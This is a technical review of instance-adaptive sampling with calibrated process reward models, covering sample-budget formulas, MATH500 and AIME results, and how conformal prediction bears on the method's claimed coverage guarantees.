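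$$N \ge \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

IAS uses the smallest whole number that satisfies this, up to a cap of 64.

| Estimated success probability | Samples for *C* = 0.9 | Samples for *C* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 17 |
| 0.10 | 22 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 45 | 90 (capped at 64) |
| 0.01 | 230 (capped at 64) | 459 (capped at 64) |

At *C* = 0.99, the cap applies to every estimate below about 0.07. For small *p*, the number of samples is roughly 4.6/*p*, so halving the estimate doubles the number of samples. Park and colleagues tried targets from about 0.12 to 0.993 and chose 0.99 as a reasonable balance between accuracy and compute.

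### Why a lower quantile suits the task

Take a question with a true success probability of 0.25, which needs 17 samples. A wrong estimate has very different effects depending on its direction:

| Estimate | Samples | Chance of at least one correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 | 44% |
| 0.50 | 7 | 87% |
| 0.25 | 17 | 99% |
| 0.10 | 44 | over 99.9% |

Overestimating the chance of success can result in too few samples to find a correct answer, while underestimating it wastes at most 47 samples. Anyone who sets a 99% target considers missing a correct answer worse than wasting some samples, so it makes sense to use a low estimate.

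The ten look-alike algebra prefixes from earlier, with success probabilities from 0.15 to 0.95, show how many more samples we need when we use a lower quantile instead of the mean. Suppose we want a 99% chance of at least one correct solution. Using the mean, 0.655, we would draw five samples, but the chance would then average 94% across the prefixes and be only 56% for the hardest one. Using the 10% quantile, 0.15, we would draw 29 samples, which brings every prefix above 99%. If we only want the average chance to reach 99%, 15 samples are enough. *Distributional Process Reward Models* sets its budgets this way, by averaging over the predicted quantiles.

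Park and colleagues used the 10% quantile in their main tests because it consistently performed well. They also tried the median and the 90% quantile. Even the 90% quantile often kept accuracy reasonably high while saving much more computation.

### Best-of-N on MATH500

With raw scores from the Qwen PRM, IAS sampled about one solution per question, so accuracy stayed where it was for a single attempt. After calibration, the results on MATH500 were:

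| Generator | One attempt | 64 samples | IAS | Average samples with IAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 46.2% | 40.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 62.2% | 23.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 76.6% | 75.4% | 15.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 83.7% | 15.0 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 22.0 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 85.7% | 20.1 |

Qwen-2.5-7B has the largest saving, using 23% of the full budget, but it lost 1.7 percentage points. Taking 64 samples improved this generator by only 5.5 points over a single attempt, so IAS lost nearly a third of the benefit. R1-Qwen-7B did better, keeping 93% of its benefit with 31% of the budget.

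We can't tell from these figures how much of the saving comes from adapting to each question. Best-of-N usually has diminishing returns, so giving every question 15 samples might also come close to the accuracy of 64. Park and colleagues plot several fixed budgets by difficulty level, but their tables compare IAS only with 64 samples. They stress that they aren't trying to outperform every other method, and argue that a fixed budget chosen on easy questions could be far too small for harder ones.

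The results for Math-Shepherd suggest that a small budget can indeed go a long way (the sample counts are averages per question):

| Generator | Raw scores: accuracy | Raw scores: samples | Calibrated: accuracy | Calibrated: samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.1% | 5.5 | 36.3% | 40.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.2% | 5.5 | 54.5% | 15.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 75.2% | 5.5 | 74.1% | 7.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84.4% | 5.5 | 83.5% | 6.7 |

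For both Qwen generators, calibration increased the number of samples and slightly lowered accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, it nearly tripled the number of samples and raised accuracy by 0.3 points. Only Llama-3.2-1B, the weakest generator, improved much. Park and colleagues say in their NeurIPS abstract that calibration is crucial for effective IAS. This is clearly true for the Qwen PRM, whose raw scores leave IAS almost nothing to adapt, but much less so for Math-Shepherd.

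### Why IAS saves little on AIME

On AIME, the calibrated Qwen PRM used between 91% and 100% of the full budget:

| Generator | One attempt | 64 samples | IAS | Average samples with IAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 62.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 9.3% | 15.0% | 15.2% | 60.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.9% | 11.7% | 18.9% | 58.2 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 7.8% | 18.3% | 12.2% | 61.8 |
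| R1-Qwen-7B | 14.1% | 26.7% | 18.0% | 61.7 |

This is how the rule should behave on hard problems, since any estimate below 0.07 gets all 64 samples. (Rollout noise adds to the effect by pulling the lower quantile towards zero.)

The accuracy differences are mostly noise, since there are only 60 problems and each is worth 1.7 points. With IAS, R1-Qwen-7B lost 8.7 points although its sample count fell by less than 4%, and Qwen-2.5-7B gained 7.2 points with fewer samples. Llama-3.2-1B used exactly 64 samples per question either way, yet solved one problem with IAS and none without it.

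Park and colleagues say that giving the hardest questions the most samples perhaps errs on the side of optimism, and that a system could instead answer "I don't know" or pass the question to a stronger model. Suppose three questions have success probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.002. IAS gives them 7, 21 and 64 samples. The third question gets 70% of the samples, but they have only a 12% chance of including a correct solution.

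A team with a fixed total budget would do better to maximize the expected number of questions solved. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a greedy method for this. If a question already has *k* samples, one more raises the expected number solved by

$$p(1-p)^k,$$

which is the chance that the first *k* all fail and the next one succeeds. The method keeps giving the next sample to the question with the largest gain. With 28 samples for the three questions above, it would assign 8, 20 and 0. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) maximizes the same quantity but estimates *p* by first drawing a few samples for every question, so it can work without a PRM's estimate.

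A companion paper, *Instance-Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling with Calibrated Process Reward Models*, claims in its abstract to prove that well-calibrated PRMs enable "cost-optimal reasoning". The IAS formula gives the smallest budget that meets a target for one question with a known success probability, but it doesn't minimize the compute needed to solve a given number of questions, as this example shows.

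### Adjusting the budget during beam search

In MIT News' *A smarter way for large language models to think about hard problems*, Greenewald praised the method for adapting while the generator solves the problem rather than all at once at the start. The method adapts this way only with beam search, which therefore depends on the quality of the PRM's estimates at later step positions.

The standard search in Park and colleagues' tests keeps *K* = 8 prefixes and generates *M* = 8 continuations of each, 64 in total. They tried two ways to reduce this number.

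IAS-of-M keeps all eight prefixes but generates fewer continuations. It takes the smallest lower quantile among the prefixes, looks up the number of samples for that value, divides by eight, and rounds up. If the smallest is 0.25, the rule gives 17 samples, so each prefix gets three continuations. A single prefix with a very low quantile can prevent any reduction. If seven prefixes have a lower quantile of 0.5 and the eighth has 0.01, all of them get the maximum of eight continuations.

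IAS-of-K always generates eight continuations per prefix but keeps fewer prefixes. It ranks the prefixes by lower quantile and keeps the smallest number *k* for which 8*k* continuations would be enough for the weakest prefix kept. Suppose the best two prefixes have lower quantiles of 0.40 and 0.30. Keeping only the best gives eight continuations, but a lower quantile of 0.40 requires ten. Keeping both gives 16, which is enough because 0.30 requires 13, so the search keeps two.

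Park and colleagues prove that both rules reach the target *C*, but they assume that each continuation is an independent attempt at the whole solution. In a real search, a continuation is only part of a solution, and the next round may discard the one that would have succeeded.

The accuracy on MATH500, with the share of the standard search's generations in brackets, was:

| Generator | Standard beam search | IAS-of-K | IAS-of-M |
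|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.6% | 51.8% (90%) | 53.2% (99%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.4% | 65.0% (53%) | 67.4% (67%) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 80.6% | 78.4% (55%) | 81.0% (60%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.8% | 85.4% (53%) | 85.6% (58%) |
| R1-Llama-8B | 70.2% | 83.2% (36%) | 85.4% (40%) |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 82.8% | 84.6% (33%) | 87.4% (37%) |

For the four generators that aren't R1 models, IAS-of-M stayed within about a point of the standard search. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of one or two points could be chance, but the 13-point gain for R1-Llama-8B is too large for that. A wider search may give the PRM more chances to pick a wrong continuation that it scores too highly. If so, the gain comes from narrowing the search, not from adapting the budget. Running the standard search with fewer continuations would test this.

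Park and colleagues report savings of up to about 75% for beam search and highlight the same figure on their project page. In the beam-search results for the Qwen PRM, the largest saving on MATH500 is 67%. The 74% saving comes from Llama-3.1-8B on AIME, where IAS-of-K solved four of the 60 problems and the standard search solved two. For Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, both variants used slightly more generations than the standard search.

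The searches were slow, so Park and colleagues ran them only at every fifth step, or about five times per solution. With Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval, they also cut the test sets to 100 MATH500 questions and the 30 AIME problems from 2024. They used the calibrated PRM in every beam search, so the results don't show what calibration added. They also didn't break the results down by step position.

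### How conformal prediction corrects a quantile

Park and colleagues write on their project page that IAS allocates computation with "mathematical guarantees". These guarantees build on conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out data to correct a model's prediction intervals. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) applied conformal prediction to quantiles in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*.

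For a lower bound on the success probability, the method works as follows:

1. Split the data at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the lower quantile on the training set.
3. For each example in the calibration set, subtract the true value from the predicted quantile. A positive result means the prediction was too high to be a lower bound.
4. Sort these errors and find the one that about 90% of them don't exceed.
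5. Subtract that error from every future prediction.

Suppose there are 19 calibration questions and the 18th-smallest error is 0.12. A new question's error is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks among the combined errors, so there is at least an 18/20 chance that it is 0.12 or less. Subtracting 0.12 from the prediction therefore gives a lower bound that holds with at least 90% probability. A predicted quantile of 0.40 becomes 0.28, and IAS takes 15 samples instead of 10.

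This correction works however bad the original quantiles are, although bad ones lead to bounds that are too low to be useful. Across 11 datasets, Romano and colleagues found that 90% intervals from ordinary quantile networks contained the true value 88.5% of the time on average. The correction raised this average to 90.05% and made the intervals slightly shorter. They cite other work in which the actual coverage of quantile networks with a nominal coverage of 95% sometimes fell well below 50%, depending on their settings.

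The argument about ranks requires the data to be exchangeable. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) defines data as exchangeable if reordering the examples doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable.

### What the theorem guarantees

Park and colleagues' theorem combines this bound with the sampling formula. Let β̃ be the probability that the predicted lower quantile is above the true success probability. If it isn't above, IAS takes enough samples to reach the target *C*. With no cap on the number of samples, the chance of at least one correct solution is therefore at least

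$$C(1-\tilde\beta).$$

With *C* = 0.99 and β̃ = 0.1, that is 89%, so setting a target of 99% doesn't guarantee 99%.

Even the 89% guarantee depends on β̃, and the theorem establishes only that β̃ is at least the nominal 10%. Park and colleagues don't apply a conformal correction to their quantiles. Their proof introduces a constant shift to avoid needing one, but the shift cancels out because it raises the predictions and the errors by the same amount. β̃ is therefore roughly the share of calibration examples whose success rate is below the predicted quantile. If that share were 30%, the guarantee would fall to 69%. Park and colleagues don't report the share, so their theorem doesn't yet give a numerical guarantee for any of their models.

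The theorem also states its bound for a given input, while conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over inputs. Romano and colleagues say explicitly that their probability is such an average. For a single prefix, the success probability is a fixed number, and the predicted quantile is either above it or not. Suppose a prefix has a success probability of 0.15 and a predicted quantile of 0.5. IAS takes seven samples each time this prefix comes up, and their chance of including a correct solution is always 68%, which is below 89%.

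Whole categories can fall short in the same way. Suppose geometry makes up 20% of the questions and the bound holds for only 60% of those. If it holds for 97.5% of the other questions, average coverage is still 90%.

For best-of-N, only the quantile predicted from the question alone matters, and average coverage over all prefixes can hide a failure there. With eight solutions of 20 steps each, a question contributes 160 prefixes that contain some reasoning and one that contains only the question. Even if the quantile were too high for every question-only prefix, average coverage would fall by less than one percentage point.

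### When the assumptions fail

Prefixes from the same question share its difficulty. Swapping one of them with a prefix from a new question would change the joint distribution, so the data are not exchangeable. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) shows that coverage can still be guaranteed under some dependence, with a reduction that is small under suitable conditions. Nobody has calculated this reduction for reasoning prefixes.

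A simple fix is to use one randomly chosen prefix per question. Training on 250 of the 500 MATH questions and holding out the rest would leave 250 exchangeable examples. Actual coverage would then vary around 90% with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. For best-of-N, the prefix should always be the bare question.

Going from MATH to AIME breaks exchangeability, and no choice of prefixes can fix this, because we can't infer the errors on AIME questions with certainty from those on MATH. The calibrated PRM's low estimates on AIME may well be valid lower bounds for most problems, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

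Beam search can make the lower quantile's calibration unreliable even on MATH. The calibration prefixes come from ordinary sampling, whereas the search selects prefixes with high scores, which favours the ones the PRM overrates. Suppose the lower quantile is too high for 10% of prefixes, or about six of the 64 in a round. If the search ranks by the same estimates and these six rank highest, they make up six of the eight prefixes it keeps.

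The theorem also assumes an unlimited number of samples. With the cap of 64, a question with a success probability of 0.01 has only a 47% chance of getting a correct solution, however accurate the estimate is. The cap matters most on AIME, where nearly every question reaches it.

The theorem counts a question as solved if any sample is correct, which matches the real accuracy only if the PRM always selects a correct solution when one exists. No generator reached 89% accuracy with IAS on MATH500, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the cap and the PRM's selection errors can both lower accuracy.

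Taking more samples can't fully make up for a bad choice. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *OC-PRM*, show that a PRM's false positives put a ceiling on best-of-N accuracy, while its false negatives mainly increase the number of samples needed. To see why, suppose a PRM accepts a share *a* of correct solutions and a share *b* of wrong ones, and we pick an accepted solution at random. As the number of samples grows, the chance that our pick is correct approaches

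$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

With *p* = 0.25, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, the limit is 75%. If *b* were zero, the limit would be 100% for any positive *a*.

More samples can make the result worse. When ReasonEval chose among 64 solutions from R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500, accuracy fell to 62.8%, from 75.6% for a single attempt. IAS with the calibrated ReasonEval used about 11 samples and reached 70.2%, so here drawing fewer samples helped mainly by giving ReasonEval fewer wrong solutions to choose from.

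### Guarantees for groups

A team can turn the average guarantee into one for each category or range of step positions by running the conformal correction separately in each group. In the geometry example, the errors on geometry questions would produce a larger correction, which would raise coverage there to 90%. The correction for the other questions would become smaller or even negative, saving samples.

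*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) shows how to handle overlapping groups, such as geometry questions and late steps. The ordinary conformal correction is a quantile regression with only an intercept, fitted to the calibration errors. The paper adds a term for each group, so a late geometry prefix gets both the geometry adjustment and the late-step adjustment.

The amount of calibration data limits how finely questions can be grouped. With 250 calibration questions, each of MATH's seven subjects has about 36, and the actual coverage in a subject would have a standard deviation of about four percentage points. Splitting each subject into five difficulty levels would leave about seven questions per group. A separate 90% bound needs at least nine, because with fewer, even correcting by the largest calibration error doesn't guarantee 90% coverage. The only valid lower bound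 for a smaller group is zero, so every question in it would get the maximum number of samples.

Step positions are easier to cover, since most questions can provide one prefix for each range of positions. The guarantee would then apply to prefixes that reach a given range through ordinary sampling, but not to prefixes selected by beam search.

Group corrections also can't guarantee coverage for individual prefixes, because prefixes within a group differ. They can't cover groups missing from the calibration data either. For AIME, a team would need success rates from enough similar competition problems to hold some out. Even then, a valid lower bound wouldn't save much computation on problems the generator almost never solves.
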